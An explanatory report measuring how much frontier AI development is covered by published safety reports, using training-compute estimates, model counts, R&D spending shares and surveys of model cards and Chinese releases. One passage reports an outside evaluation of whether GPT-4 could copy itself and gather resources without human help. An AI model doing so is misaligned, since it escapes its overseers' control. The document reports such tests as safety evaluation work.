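# How much of frontier AI development is covered by published safety reporting

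## Safety reports and what it means for them to cover frontier AI

Companies that build large general-purpose AI models often publish a safety document when they release a new model. It usually describes what the developer tested, which safeguards it added and what risks remain. Some developers call this document a system card and others call it a model card, while California law requires a version called a transparency report. "Safety report" is the umbrella term for any public document that contains safety findings about a named model.

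A frontier model is a general-purpose model at or near the highest capability or training compute of its time. Developers release such models in many versions, keep some for their own staff, and train others that they abandon. Coverage is how much of this activity the published safety reports describe, and it depends heavily on what one counts.

### From first experiments to later updates

Researchers begin developing a frontier model by training small models to compare designs and mixtures of data. Occasionally they also start a large run and abandon it. The final training run produces a model for actual use. Its size is measured by training compute, the total number of floating-point operations (FLOP), such as multiplications, used in the run. Large models take 10^25 FLOP or more. Developers then train the model further. For its GPT models, OpenAI has described a second stage called reinforcement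 learning from human feedback, in which it trains the model towards answers that human raters prefer.

GPT-4 is a convenient example because OpenAI published some of the dates in its development. According to OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card*, the model finished training in August 2022. That month, OpenAI began recruiting outside experts to look for flaws (red teaming), eventually engaging more than fifty, and it used their findings in further rounds of training and filtering. OpenAI ran its own adversarial tests on the launch version on 10 March 2023 and released the model four days later (Guzman, 2023, *OpenAI releases a ‘still limited’ GPT-4*), along with the system card. For about seven months, then, the model existed and outsiders were testing it, but the public had no system card.

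An interval like this can include two further stages. In internal deployment, a developer uses its own model, for instance to write code or do research. This can begin well before a release, or without a planned release. In limited access, selected testers or customers get the model before everyone else. Developers don't usually publish a safety report at either stage. *System Cards and the Public Form of AI Accountability* (Samadi, 2026) ties the system card to a system's release or major update.

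After releasing a model, a developer may add a smaller and cheaper version, a setting that lets the model reason for longer, or a round of extra training. These variants may share a report with the original model. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, says it publishes a system card each time it releases a model. For a smaller change, developers may publish only an addendum, or nothing at all. Samadi points to a newer complication, which is that OpenAI has put system-card material on web pages it can update, so its earlier claims may not stay on record.

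A card can also leave out part of the release it accompanies. The GPT-4 system card explicitly excludes the model's image capabilities and custom fine-tuning. Much of its discussion of risk concerns a version called GPT-4-early, which had few safeguards, because OpenAI wanted to describe the dangers before it had reduced them. That discussion is useful, but someone who knows only that GPT-4 has a system card could overestimate how much of the release it covers.

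### The documents and how they came about

The model card, the oldest of these documents, had little to do with catastrophic risk. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) proposed that every released machine-learning model come with a record of one to two pages. The concern was systems that worked well for some people and badly for others, such as commercial face recognition software that failed to detect the face of Joy Buolamwini, a graduate student. A model card would state what the model was for and who should use it, and would break down its performance by group, such as age, race and sex, and by combinations of groups. The paper included two sample cards, one for a model that detected smiles in photographs and one for a model that detected toxic comments.

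Developers of general-purpose models adopted the model card format, though it does not fully suit those models. According to *EvalCards* (2025), the original template has a place for ethical considerations but no dedicated structure for safety evaluations or risk assessments. A developer can therefore complete every section of a model card without publishing any safety results.

The system card came from a different complaint, that describing a single model is too narrow. In 2022 Meta published a prototype explaining how Instagram ranks posts in a user's feed, which involves several models, ranking rules and design choices working together. The following year, OpenAI acknowledged both model cards and system cards as inspiration for its GPT-4 system card, which shifted the focus towards severe risks. Among other tests, OpenAI had the Alignment Research Center, an outside group, make a preliminary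 check of whether GPT-4 could copy itself and gather resources without human help. The conclusion was that it probably could not yet do so. The term now means a developer's report on a model as deployed, usually covering test results, safeguards and remaining risks.

Developers do not use these names consistently. Samadi observes that Google DeepMind's "model cards" for its Gemini models include red teaming and classifications of severe risk. In *Blueprints of Trust*, Sidhpurwala, Fox and colleagues (2025) counted 22 system cards at Meta, many of them about features such as feeds and search on Facebook and Instagram. They also treat Microsoft's "Transparency Notes" for its Copilot products as system cards under another name. A researcher who counted only documents titled "system card" would include an explanation of Instagram's feed and exclude a Gemini card with safety results, so identifying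 safety reports requires reading the documents.

Safety reporting became a voluntary commitment in July 2023, when several companies promised the US government that they would publish reports on their models. The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) commits them to reports for "all new significant model public releases within scope", including the safety evaluations they conducted and the results of adversarial testing. Where the commitments mention particular models, they apply only to models more powerful overall than "the current industry frontier", for which the text gives GPT-4 and Claude 2 as examples. If "current" means July 2023, the threshold is fixed and a great many later models exceed it. If it means the frontier at the time of each release, only a model more powerful than everything already on the market needs a report. Under either reading, the commitment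 excludes models that are not publicly released, and the text does not define "significant".

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, the UK government announced that sixteen companies from several continents had signed a further set of commitments. These are reproduced in *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) by AGORA, an online archive of AI laws and policies. They centre on another kind of document, the safety framework, which is a published policy on how a developer will assess and limit severe risks. The companies also promised to report publicly on capabilities and limitations, and to assess risks before deployment and, "as appropriate", before and during training. Assessment can therefore begin well before the point at which developers usually publish reports. The companies may withhold details if publishing them would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets to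 a degree disproportionate to the public benefit.

METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, counted twelve companies that had published a framework by December 2025 (*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, 2025). Ten of them are among the sixteen original Seoul signatories, and the other two are Magic and NVIDIA. The six signatories that METR does not list include IBM, Mistral AI and Zhipu.ai. A typical framework names capability thresholds, such as the ability to help a novice make a biological weapon, and sets out what the developer will do if a model reaches one. Nine of the twelve frameworks also specify when or how often the developer will run its evaluations. Later reports can be judged against a framework, but the framework should not itself be counted as a report because it contains no results for any particular model.

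California then wrote part of the practice into law. The statute, available in AGORA as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires a transparency report when a developer deploys a new or substantially modified frontier model, as the law defines it. Every frontier developer must give the model's release date, the languages and types of output it supports, its intended uses and any restrictions on use, as well as a website and a way to contact the developer. Only large developers, those with yearly revenue above $500 million, must also summarize their catastrophic-risk assessments and the results, and state how far outside evaluators were involved. A smaller developer could therefore comply with a report that contains no safety findings. Developers may redact trade secrets and security-sensitive material if they explain the redaction, and they may put the required information in a system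 card or model card instead of a separate document.

The newest form of safety report covers a whole company at a given date. Anthropic began publishing Risk Reports in 2026 under version 3 of its safety framework, and expects to produce one every three to six months. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, each report covers all of the company's publicly deployed models, but covers internal models only when Anthropic determines that they could pose significant risks beyond those of the public ones. The reports can therefore include unreleased models, which a system card tied to a release would miss, although Anthropic decides which of them qualify. In April 2026 Anthropic authorised its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which takes part in the company's governance, to request external review of the reports and approve the choice of reviewers.

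### Coverage as a fraction

Coverage is the share of a stated set of models or training runs that safety reports account for, under a stated rule for what counts as a report. As a formula:

C = Σ w(i) r(i) / Σ w(i)

Both sums run over every item i in the set. r(i) is 1 if item i has a qualifying report and 0 if it doesn't, and w(i) is the item's weight. If every weight is 1, C is the share of items with a qualifying report. The weight can instead be the amount of use a model gets or the compute that went into it, so that a report on a model with more use or compute raises C by more.

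A hypothetical developer with two model families makes ten releases in one year, two flagships and eight variants of them. It also runs three more models only in-house. It publishes two system cards, one for each flagship. The flagships account for 90% of all use, and their final training runs took 12% of the compute the developer spent on training that year. The rest went to experiments, abandoned runs and the other models.

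| Set of items | Weight | Calculation | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model families | 1 each | 2 ÷ 2 | 100% |
| Public releases | 1 each | 2 ÷ 10 | 20% |
| Public releases and internal models | 1 each | 2 ÷ 13 | about 15% |
| Public releases | Share of use | 90 ÷ 100 | 90% |
| All training runs | Compute | 12 ÷ 100 | 12% |

All five figures are correct, so a company spokesman and a critic could truthfully cite different ones. Which figure matters depends on the reader's concern. Someone concerned about harm to ordinary users has reason to look at the 90%, since most conversations take place with a model that has a card. The 90% is close to irrelevant for someone concerned about what a developer does with its most capable systems before the public hears of them, because it doesn't count internal models. Much of the compute outside the 12% may have gone into small or failed models that nobody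 will ever use, so the 12% doesn't imply that 88% of the danger goes unreported.

The rule for which models a safety card covers can change the result as much as the choice of weights can. The 20% figure assumes that a flagship's card covers only the flagship. If variants can share their parent's card, all ten releases have a report, and coverage rises to 100%, or to about 77% if internal models are included. Sharing seems fair for a smaller, weaker copy of a model that the developer has already tested. It is much harder to defend for a variant that gained new abilities in later training, and outsiders often cannot tell which kind of variant a release is.

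A stricter rule can lower coverage. It might count a report only if it contains results from dangerous-capability evaluations, which test whether a model could carry out, or seriously help with, something like a cyberattack or the development of a biological weapon. If one of the two cards has no such results, coverage by family falls to 50% and coverage by release, without sharing, falls to 10%. Coverage also depends on how the rule treats company-wide risk reports. If a few paragraphs about a model count as a report on it, a single document that discusses all ten releases would raise r(i) to 1 for each of them.

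The same arithmetic gives an odd result for the 2023 commitments. If the bar is read as moving with the industry, the commitments don't cover a variant that is weaker than some model already on sale. If all eight of the invented developer's variants were weaker in this way, it could publish no cards for them and still fully meet the commitments.

Weighting coverage by compute is also difficult in practice, because anyone can check whether a card exists but the compute behind a model is often secret. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) omits the model's size, hardware and training compute, citing competition and safety. Even a model with a long published report may therefore lack the number needed for a compute-weighted figure, which leaves outsiders to estimate it. For in-house models, outsiders may not know how many to include in the denominator. A coverage figure can be interpreted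 only if it comes with its unit, its weighting and the rule for what counts as a report.

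## How many large models and training runs there are

Outsiders have no complete list of large models or training runs against which to measure the coverage of safety reporting. They have to rely on public information, such as satellite images of data centres or executives' remarks about cost. Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects data on AI development, does much of this work, so most of the available numbers depend on its definitions.

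### Estimating the compute behind one model

If a developer discloses a model's size and the amount of data it was trained on, the calculation takes one line:

C = 6ND

C is training compute in FLOP, N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and D is the number of tokens (the words and word fragments in the training data). The 6 comes from the mechanics of training. For each token, every parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition, which makes two operations. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes roughly four more. Meta disclosed both numbers for Llama 3.1, whose largest version has 405 billion parameters and 15.6 trillion tokens of training data:

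6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

Epoch AI lists the same figure. Many newer models use only a fraction of their parameters on each token. For these models, N must be the number of parameters used per token, because the advertised total gives an answer that is too high, possibly by many times.

When a developer keeps the size or the data secret, the hardware may still be visible. Training compute is then the number of chips, times the peak speed of each chip, times the utilisation, times the length of the run. Utilisation is the share of their peak speed that the chips actually reach, since they spend time waiting for data and for one another. Suppose a developer runs 100,000 chips, each capable of 10^15 FLOP per second, at 35% utilisation for 90 days, or about 7.8 million seconds:

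100,000 × 10^15 × 0.35 × (7.8 × 10^6) ≈ 2.7 × 10^26 FLOP

The estimates of 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP for GPT-4 and 4.6 × 10^26 for xAI's Grok-3 are based on this kind of evidence. The inputs are multiplied together, so their errors multiply too. An Nvidia H100, the standard training chip of 2023 and 2024, performs about 10^15 operations per second on 16-bit numbers but twice as many on 8-bit numbers, and developers don't always say which they used. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) allows for utilisation from 20% to 60%. Even when the chips and dates are known exactly, uncertainty about number format and utilisation can make the highest estimate six times the lowest.

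Compute can also be estimated from a stated cost. Dividing the cost by the hourly price of a chip gives chip-hours, which the hardware formula converts to FLOP. Anthropic's comments suggest that Claude 3.7 Sonnet cost "a few tens of millions of dollars" to train. If that means $30 million at $2 per chip-hour, the training run used 15 million chip-hours, or about 1.9 × 10^25 FLOP with the same chips and utilisation as before. If it means $90 million at $1.50 per chip-hour, the run used 7.6 × 10^25 FLOP. Epoch AI's range for the model is 1.1 × 10^25 to 1.0 × 10^26 FLOP, a ninefold spread, and the phrase is probably too vague to support a much narrower range.

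For models with no useful disclosures, Epoch AI estimates training compute from benchmark scores. For each benchmark, it fits an S-shaped curve of score against compute using models whose compute it knows, then finds the compute that matches the undisclosed model's score. It takes the median of these estimates across benchmarks. Epoch tested the method by holding back known compute figures one at a time and estimating them. The estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average (with a 90% interval from 1.1 to 5.0), and the one for DeepSeek-V2 was more than four times too high. Epoch doesn't use the method for reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1, which do extra computation while answering and so may score better than their training compute would predict.

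Two of these methods give very different estimates for GPT-4.5. The list gives 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP, based on benchmark scores. In a separate analysis of OpenAI's spending, Epoch AI estimated that the model was trained on 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days. At 35% utilisation, the smallest cluster and shortest run give 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP, and the largest and longest give 5.0 × 10^26. The low end would match the benchmark figure only if utilisation was near 20%. The hardware evidence therefore mostly places GPT-4.5 above 10^26 FLOP, despite the lower benchmark estimate.

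### Counting the models

Epoch AI found 33 publicly disclosed models trained with at least 10^25 FLOP, the threshold in the EU's AI Act. It reviewed recent releases from companies with enough chips for a large run, searched leaderboards, including Chinese ones, for models that scored as well as known large models, and checked the most-downloaded large models on Hugging Face, a site that hosts open models. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* puts the count at "over 30" as of June 2025, with about two announced per month on average during 2024.

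The 33 entries are of very uneven quality:

| Precision grade | Models | Typical evidence |
|---|---|---|
| High | 9 | Parameters and data, or hardware and training time |
| Low | 14 | Benchmark scores, remarks about cost, partial hardware details |
| Speculative | 10 | Comparison with related models and the developer's resources |

The nine high-precision entries come from Meta, NVIDIA, xAI, Inflection and three Chinese developers, with none from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. Eight of the ten speculative entries, including OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, have no compute figure, only a judgement that the model is probably above the threshold. Inflection-2 is the only entry whose stated basis is a total published by the developer. The count is therefore least reliable for several of the developers whose safety reports attract the most attention.

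The wider database uses a different scale, in which a "Confident" figure is accurate to within a factor of 3, a "Likely" one to within a factor of 10 and a "Speculative" one to within a factor of 30. If an estimate of 5 × 10^25 is graded "Likely", the true value could therefore be anywhere from 5 × 10^24 to 5 × 10^26, so it could be above or below the EU's threshold.

Another 22 models probably fall below 10^25 FLOP, but Epoch AI couldn't confidently rule them out. If all 22 were above that threshold, the total would rise from 33 to 55, and eleven reports on large models would cover a fifth of the total instead of a third.

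The count also depends on what qualifies as a model. The list includes base models but not later versions built on them, so all the fine-tuned releases of Llama 3.1 405B count as one entry. If some system cards described such variants, dividing the number of cards by 33 would give a misleading coverage figure, possibly above 100%. The list also includes Llama 4 Behemoth, which Meta had announced but was still training, and a developer can't reasonably be expected to have published a final safety report on an unfinished model.

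The larger gap is models that nobody has announced. In *Tracking large-scale AI models*, Rahman, Owen and You (2024) searched for models above a much lower threshold, 10^23 FLOP, using leaderboards, model repositories and news searches in English and 15 other languages. They confirmed 81 models and found another 86 that might qualify but lacked confirmed training details. Some commercial products were even harder to classify because outsiders couldn't tell whether the company had trained its own model or was renting someone else's. They also noted that some developers may keep large models secret, but they did not know how many. In the 2025 report, Epoch AI thought it likely that the very largest models of any given time become publicly known. That seems reasonable for models a company wants to sell, since customers have to hear of them, but less so for models it builds for its own use.

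### Which side of a legal line

California's reporting law sets its threshold at 10^26 FLOP. Epoch AI estimates that Claude Opus 4, which Anthropic released in May 2025, took between 5 × 10^25 and 2 × 10^26 FLOP to train. Epoch bases this estimate on comparisons with other models and uses no disclosed figure for Opus 4 itself. It reasons that Claude 3.5 Sonnet probably took 1 to 4 × 10^25 FLOP, that Claude Sonnet 4 may be a scaled-up successor, and that Opus 4 is a larger model that may be comparable in scale to GPT-4.5 and Grok-3.

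The legal line is twice the lower end of the range and half the upper end. The central estimate, 1.5 × 10^26, is above the line, but it is graded "speculative", and if it is too high by more than a factor of 1.5, the model falls below the line. An outsider therefore can't tell from this estimate whether the model is over the line. This matters little for Opus 4, because Anthropic says it publishes a system card with each model release anyway. It would matter much more for a developer that publishes only what the law requires, since a missing report could mean either a violation or a model that was never in scope.

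Claude 3.7 Sonnet is easier to classify. Its estimated training compute ranges from just above the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP to California's threshold of 10^26, which is precise enough to place it between the two.

### Projections, and the missing figures for 2026

On the June 2025 list, only Grok-3 and Claude Opus 4 have central estimates above 10^26 FLOP. A month earlier, Epoch AI had projected about 10 such models by the start of 2026, 30 by the start of 2027 and over 200 by the start of 2030.

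The projection first estimates the compute used in the largest training run of each future year, based on how much the developer spends on chips, how much computing a dollar buys and how long the run lasts. It then projects how many notable models (those that are state of the art, highly cited or otherwise historically important) will appear each year and spreads them over a range of sizes below the largest, following the pattern from 2010 to 2024. The result is the number of these models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP.

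| Scenario | Cost of largest cluster in 2030 | Models above 10^26 by 2027 | By 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative | $30 billion | about 10 | 61 |
| Median | $200 billion | about 30 | 235 |
| Aggressive | $1 trillion | about 80 | 528 |

In the median scenario, the compute of the largest run grows 4.6-fold each year, the yearly number of notable models grows by 18%, and the number of models within a factor of ten of the largest grows by 11%. In the conservative scenario, investment levels off once the clusters already under construction are finished. In the aggressive scenario, investors expect AI to automate much of the economy and spend accordingly. The researchers lowered spending in the median and aggressive scenarios after finding that the first versions needed an implausible amount of electricity.

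Most of the exclusions lower the count. A model counts only if it had a new training run above the threshold, so DeepSeek-R1, which DeepSeek made by training its V3 model further, doesn't add to the total. The count also omits models that developers never reveal. The result depends on the distribution of sizes too, and using a different year's distribution can change it by up to a factor of two. These projections may not match the number of safety reports due, because a law may count modified versions separately.

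Within a few months, the assumption that training compute would keep growing looked less certain. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) argues that OpenAI trained GPT-5 with less compute than its predecessor, and that most state-of-the-art models since GPT-4 had used less than three times GPT-4's compute. GPT-4 used about 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, and three times that is about 6 × 10^25, so most leading models up to September 2025 would have been below the 10^26 line. The article predicts that growth will resume, partly because developers were adding so many chips. If growth did pause for a year, the figure of 30 by the start of 2027 is probably high, though still within the range of the scenarios.

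Checking this against the models of 2026 is difficult because the June 2025 list predates them and estimates for them are missing. A September 2026 entry in Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, a running series of short findings, ranks GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-5.6 Sol by capability. However, none of the findings listed from mid-September to mid-November updates the model count or gives training compute for a 2026 model. Online commenters have guessed the parameter counts (N) of some closed models from the memory of the chips likely to run them, but even a correct guess would not be enough to calculate training compute, because the formula also requires the amount of training data (D).

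The information about how much computing power developers have is better. OpenAI disclosed that its data centres drew about 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025. To convert that into chips, Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) assumes that OpenAI's purchases followed Nvidia's sales mix and divides the power by what each type of server consumes. The result is the equivalent of 1.74 million H100s, with a 90% interval from 1.25 to 2.19 million. A separate calculation from reported cloud spending gives a similar figure of 1.64 million. The evidence for Anthropic is weaker. Its power figure, which comes from a memo that OpenAI, a competitor, wrote for investors, puts Anthropic at about three-quarters of OpenAI's capacity, but Anthropic's reported cloud spending for 2025 was only 42% of OpenAI's.

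A developer with a million H100-equivalents could run dozens of GPT-4-scale training runs at once, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). The same source puts OpenAI's compute commitments for 2026 at roughly $50 billion. At $2 per chip-hour and 35% utilisation, a run of 10^26 FLOP, California's threshold, costs about $160 million, or 0.3% of those commitments. So cost wouldn't stop OpenAI from training many models above the threshold in a year, and the number it announces may be a poor guide to the number it trains. Companies other than the best-known ones also have the means to train large models. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the AI labs within Google and Meta together probably used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025.

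### From models to training runs

Training runs are harder to count than models because most never become a product, and there is no public list of those that don't. Spending gives some idea of how much compute goes into these runs and into related work such as generating synthetic training data.

The first estimate of the split was for OpenAI in 2024. Press reports based on documents shown to investors put its costs at $3 billion for training compute, $1.8 billion for inference (running finished models for users), and $1 billion for research compute, which the accounts spread over "multiple years". Epoch AI assumed two years, which implies that OpenAI bought $2 billion of research compute in 2024. Nobody outside OpenAI knows how it separates "training" from "research", so Epoch AI combined the two into $5 billion of research and development compute.

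The other half of the calculation is the cost of the final training runs. The researchers counted models that OpenAI released or announced between the second quarter of 2024 and the first quarter of 2025, to allow for the delay between training and release. These included GPT-4o, GPT-4.5, the video model Sora Turbo and the o-series reasoning models. The total came to about $500 million, roughly a tenth of R&D compute. GPT-4.5 accounts for most of this, at about $390 million if we take the middle of the ranges for its cluster, duration and hourly price. An error in the GPT-4.5 estimate would therefore shift the overall result.

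The spending data also have problems. The investor documents date from September 2024, so their figures for the last quarter are projections. If OpenAI spread its research costs over four years instead of two, R&D compute would be $7 billion and the share spent on final runs would drop to about 7%.

Two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, later disclosed their R&D compute spending when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, used the filings to repeat the analysis. They converted each released model's training compute into dollars 50,000 times, drawing utilisation and chip prices at random from plausible ranges, to see how much the result varied.

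| Developer | Period of spending | R&D compute | Share in final runs of released models |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |

MiniMax's figure depends heavily on Hailuo 02, a video model whose final run may have cost between $5 million and $51 million. Excluding the Hailuo models lowers the share to 12.2%, but this is an underestimate because the total still includes the cost of the experiments behind them. Z.ai's R&D figure includes payments to outside computing providers but not hardware the company owns, so its true share may be lower than 12.3%.

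Denain and Wu also considered whether companies behind the frontier need fewer experiments because they can copy what has worked elsewhere. MiniMax's higher share of spending on final runs fits that idea, but Z.ai's share doesn't, and Denain and Wu draw no firm conclusion from three companies. Final runs did take a minority of the money at all three, despite a large difference in size.

The split between experiments and final training runs is unknown for other leading developers. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on R&D compute and $2.7 billion on inference in 2025, but these figures come from press reports and don't show this split. Anthropic's share-sale filing lists $8.95 billion for compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books*, but that total includes the cost of serving customers. At OpenAI,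 the share of R&D compute used for final runs may well have fallen after 2024. Epoch AI cites projections of about $9 billion of R&D compute for 2025, up from $5 billion, and OpenAI's flagship that year took less training compute than the model before it. However, OpenAI also released other models that year, and nobody has published the full calculation.

### A ceiling on what release reports can cover

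These shares put a limit on one version of coverage. Let R be all the compute a developer spends on R&D in a given period and F the part that goes into final training runs of released models, so that s = F/R. Now apply the coverage formula to all training and research runs, weighted by compute. A report tied to a release describes the product of a final run, so r(i) can be 1 only for runs that belong to F. All other runs add to the denominator and nothing to the numerator:

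C = Σ w(i) r(i) / R ≤ F / R = s

Coverage is the share of R&D compute used for released models (s) multiplied by the fraction of that compute that qualifying reports account for (q). With OpenAI's figures for 2024, qualifying reports on every released model would cover 9.6% of R&D compute, and reports on four-fifths of the released compute would cover 7.7%. Better system cards could not raise coverage above 9.6%, but reports that go beyond releases could, such as company-wide risk reports that discuss internal models.

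The estimates of s are in dollars, however, while compute is in FLOP. Denain and Wu point out that experiments tend to use chips less efficiently than final runs do, because of failed jobs, debugging and waiting between runs. Each dollar spent on a final run therefore probably buys more FLOP. If it buys k times as many, the share in FLOP is:

s′ = ks / (ks + 1 − s)

If OpenAI's final training runs in 2024 were twice as efficient per dollar as its other compute spending, the maximum share of compute that release reports could cover would rise from 9.6% to 17.5%. If they were three times as efficient, it would rise to about 24%. The exact maximum is uncertain, but final runs would have to be more than nine times as efficient to make up half of the total.

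It isn't always clear what counts as part of a final run either. A developer can use a large model to write training data for a smaller one and release only the smaller one. Epoch AI notes that it is an open question whether the large model's training compute should count towards the smaller model. The answer could change whether a good deal of compute is counted as part of final runs.

### Why compute is an imperfect guide to risk

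With a ceiling of 10% or 20%, the risk in the remaining compute depends on how the developer divided it between large training runs and small experiments. At $2 per chip-hour and 35% utilisation, the $4.5 billion that OpenAI spent on other R&D in 2024 could have paid for about 28 runs of 10^26 FLOP, or for many thousands of small experiments that produced no model able to do much harm. The actual mix was probably much closer to the small experiments, given what R&D compute is usually used for, but there is no public breakdown by size. Two developers with the same s could present quite different risks if one of them had trained several large models and kept them for its own staff.

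A run's compute can also understate its importance. Pre-training, the first stage, in which a model learns from a large body of text, used to take about 100 times as much compute as post-training, which is all the training that follows. Around September 2024, developers found ways to use far more post-training to improve a model's reasoning. Epoch AI roughly estimates, in its article on GPT-5, that these techniques can cut the pre-training compute needed for the same performance about tenfold. In its example, a model with $20 million of pre-training and $2 million of the new post-training matches one with $200 million of pre-training and $2 million of the older kind. The saving varies by benchmark, and the data behind the estimate are limited.

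A training run that uses a small fraction of the original run's compute can change what a model is able to do. In the 2024 spending analysis, the extra training for OpenAI's o-series models is assumed to have taken between 1% and 30% of the base model's compute. Such a run adds little to a compute-weighted denominator and nothing to a count of new base models, but it might leave an earlier safety report badly out of date.

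Fixed compute thresholds can also miss capable models as training methods improve. Epoch AI cites estimates that better methods reduce the compute needed for a given level of ability by a factor of 1.8 to 5.3 a year. A model that needed 10^26 FLOP in one year could therefore be matched two years later with about 3 × 10^25 FLOP at the slowest rate, or less than 4 × 10^24 at the fastest. At the fastest rate, the compute needed would fall below even the EU's threshold, so a developer could match a model that once required a report without appearing in any count of large models.

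Compute is still useful for finding the models that matter. It correlates with performance closely enough for the benchmark method to be accurate to within about a factor of two on average, and an unreported run of 10^26 FLOP deserves more attention than one a thousandth of the size. A count of the large runs each developer completed, noting which led to a release, would be more informative than the share of total compute. Developers have the records to produce this count, but outsiders can only infer how many such runs the budget would have allowed.

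## Counts of model releases with published safety results

Released models are easier to count than training runs because anyone can look up a public model and check whether its developer published a safety report. The largest such count comes from SemiAnalysis, a California technology research firm. In October 2026, it reported that it had found published safety results for 31 of 857 releases (3.6%) by nine leading Chinese developers. A study of popular models on Hugging Face reported 99.6%, but it counted something much easier to find.

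### 857 releases by nine Chinese developers

SemiAnalysis listed the models that Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent, Baidu, DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.ai, MiniMax and StepFun released between 2021 and 15 September 2026. The main results, as reported for Reuters by Baptista, in *Selon un rapport, les développeurs chinois d'IA ne publient les résultats*, leave two of the rows below to be worked out by subtraction:

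| Outcome | Releases | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Safety result available by launch | 9 | 1.1% |
| Safety result found, but not available by launch | 22 | 2.6% |
| In neither of the reported groups | 13 | 1.5% |
| No safety disclosure found | 813 | 94.9% |

According to Arab 48's *فجوة إفصاح في اختبارات سلامة الذكاء الاصطناعي بالصين* (2026), the researchers recorded when each model first appeared in public, then searched model cards, launch notes and technical reports for safety results. They counted a release only if they found a number or a substantive conclusion about that particular model, on harmful output, jailbreaks (prompts that get a model past its safeguards), privacy, refusals or dangerous capabilities. They didn't accept a general statement that a developer had trained a model to be safe or had evaluated it.

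In a public document about how it trains its models, DeepSeek says that it carries out safety evaluations and adversarial tests and is developing internal systems for managing risk. The document doesn't count under the SemiAnalysis rule because it doesn't give the test results or identify the model tested.

The standard is otherwise fairly lenient, since one refusal rate for one named model would apparently be enough. The 3.6% therefore doesn't result from requiring a full system card for every release. SemiAnalysis also applied a much stricter standard to the most capable models, and found no major Chinese developer that had released a frontier text model with public dangerous-capability tests spanning cyber, biological and loss-of-control risks.

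Baptista reports 31 releases with a matched result and 813 with no disclosure, for a total of 844. Neither he nor Arab 48 accounts for the other 13 releases. They may be models with general safety claims, or with results that the researchers couldn't tie to a single release. Counting all 13 as covered would raise the share only to 5.1%.

Excluding research models from the list changes the share with published safety results only slightly. One could argue for excluding them because nobody should expect a safety report for a model that only a few academics will download. SemiAnalysis collected 741 models intended for products and 116 research models. Even if all 31 results belong to product models, excluding the research models raises the share to only 4.2%.

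A more serious limitation is that most of these 857 releases can't be frontier models. Epoch AI's worldwide list of models trained with at least 10^25 FLOP had 33 entries in June 2025. The number has surely grown since, but it would have to be many times larger for such models to make up most of the SemiAnalysis list. A developer that reported carefully on its flagship and ignored forty small models would do very badly in this count. Someone worried about catastrophic risk might reasonably prefer that developer to one that published a toxicity score for each small model and nothing on its flagship. The 3.6% figure covers all releases from nine companies, and the share for their most capable models could be quite different.

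The list begins two years before OpenAI published its GPT-4 system card, so it includes models from a time when few developers would have thought to publish such results. A single total for almost six years of releases also can't show whether practice is improving. A model from early September 2026 counts the same as one from 2023, although its developer had only days to publish anything before the study closed. The 3.6% could therefore still rise as developers publish late results for recent models, but the 1.1% can rise only if SemiAnalysis missed something, because the launch days have passed.

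SemiAnalysis gave no American figure to compare with the 3.6% for Chinese releases. The Indian Express, which carried the Reuters story, notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have published safety reports for some of their major launches. Those launches are a selection of prominent models, whereas the Chinese figure includes every release the researchers could find. A fair comparison would need a list of everything the American companies released over the same years, including small and experimental models, with the same rule applied to each. The American share might well be higher than 3.6%, but it would almost certainly be lower than the flagship models alone suggest.

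### Nearly every popular model has a card

A model card on Hugging Face is the page a visitor sees when opening a model. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined the 500 most-downloaded models on the site as of 11 January 2026. Of these, 498 (99.6%) had a card of some kind, and the study counted 376 (75.2%) as having safety-specific fields.

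The second figure was measured differently from SemiAnalysis's, though the two sound similar. Chae and colleagues searched the cards for keywords based on a list of AI risks from NIST, the US standards agency. The most common matches were for information security (288 models), chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers (256), and harmful bias (183). A keyword search can't distinguish a test result from a warning or a passing mention. If each match meant a test, more than half of the most popular open models would come with published findings about weapons of mass destruction, which is very hard to believe.

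Chae and colleagues found that the safety sections of cards often contain a disclaimer such as "may generate harmful content", with no details of how the model was tested, what went wrong or under what kind of attack. They also found that safety information is often buried in a general description of the model. The 75.2% figure therefore probably overstates the share of models with safety results. It could also miss some models, since a developer may put its results in a technical report that the card links to.

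A small chat model could have a card whose only line about safety is the disclaimer above. It would count towards the 99.6% because it has a card, and it might well match a keyword and count towards the 75.2%. Under the SemiAnalysis rule it would count as zero, because it has no published result. If all 857 Chinese releases were like this, all would have cards but none would have published safety results.

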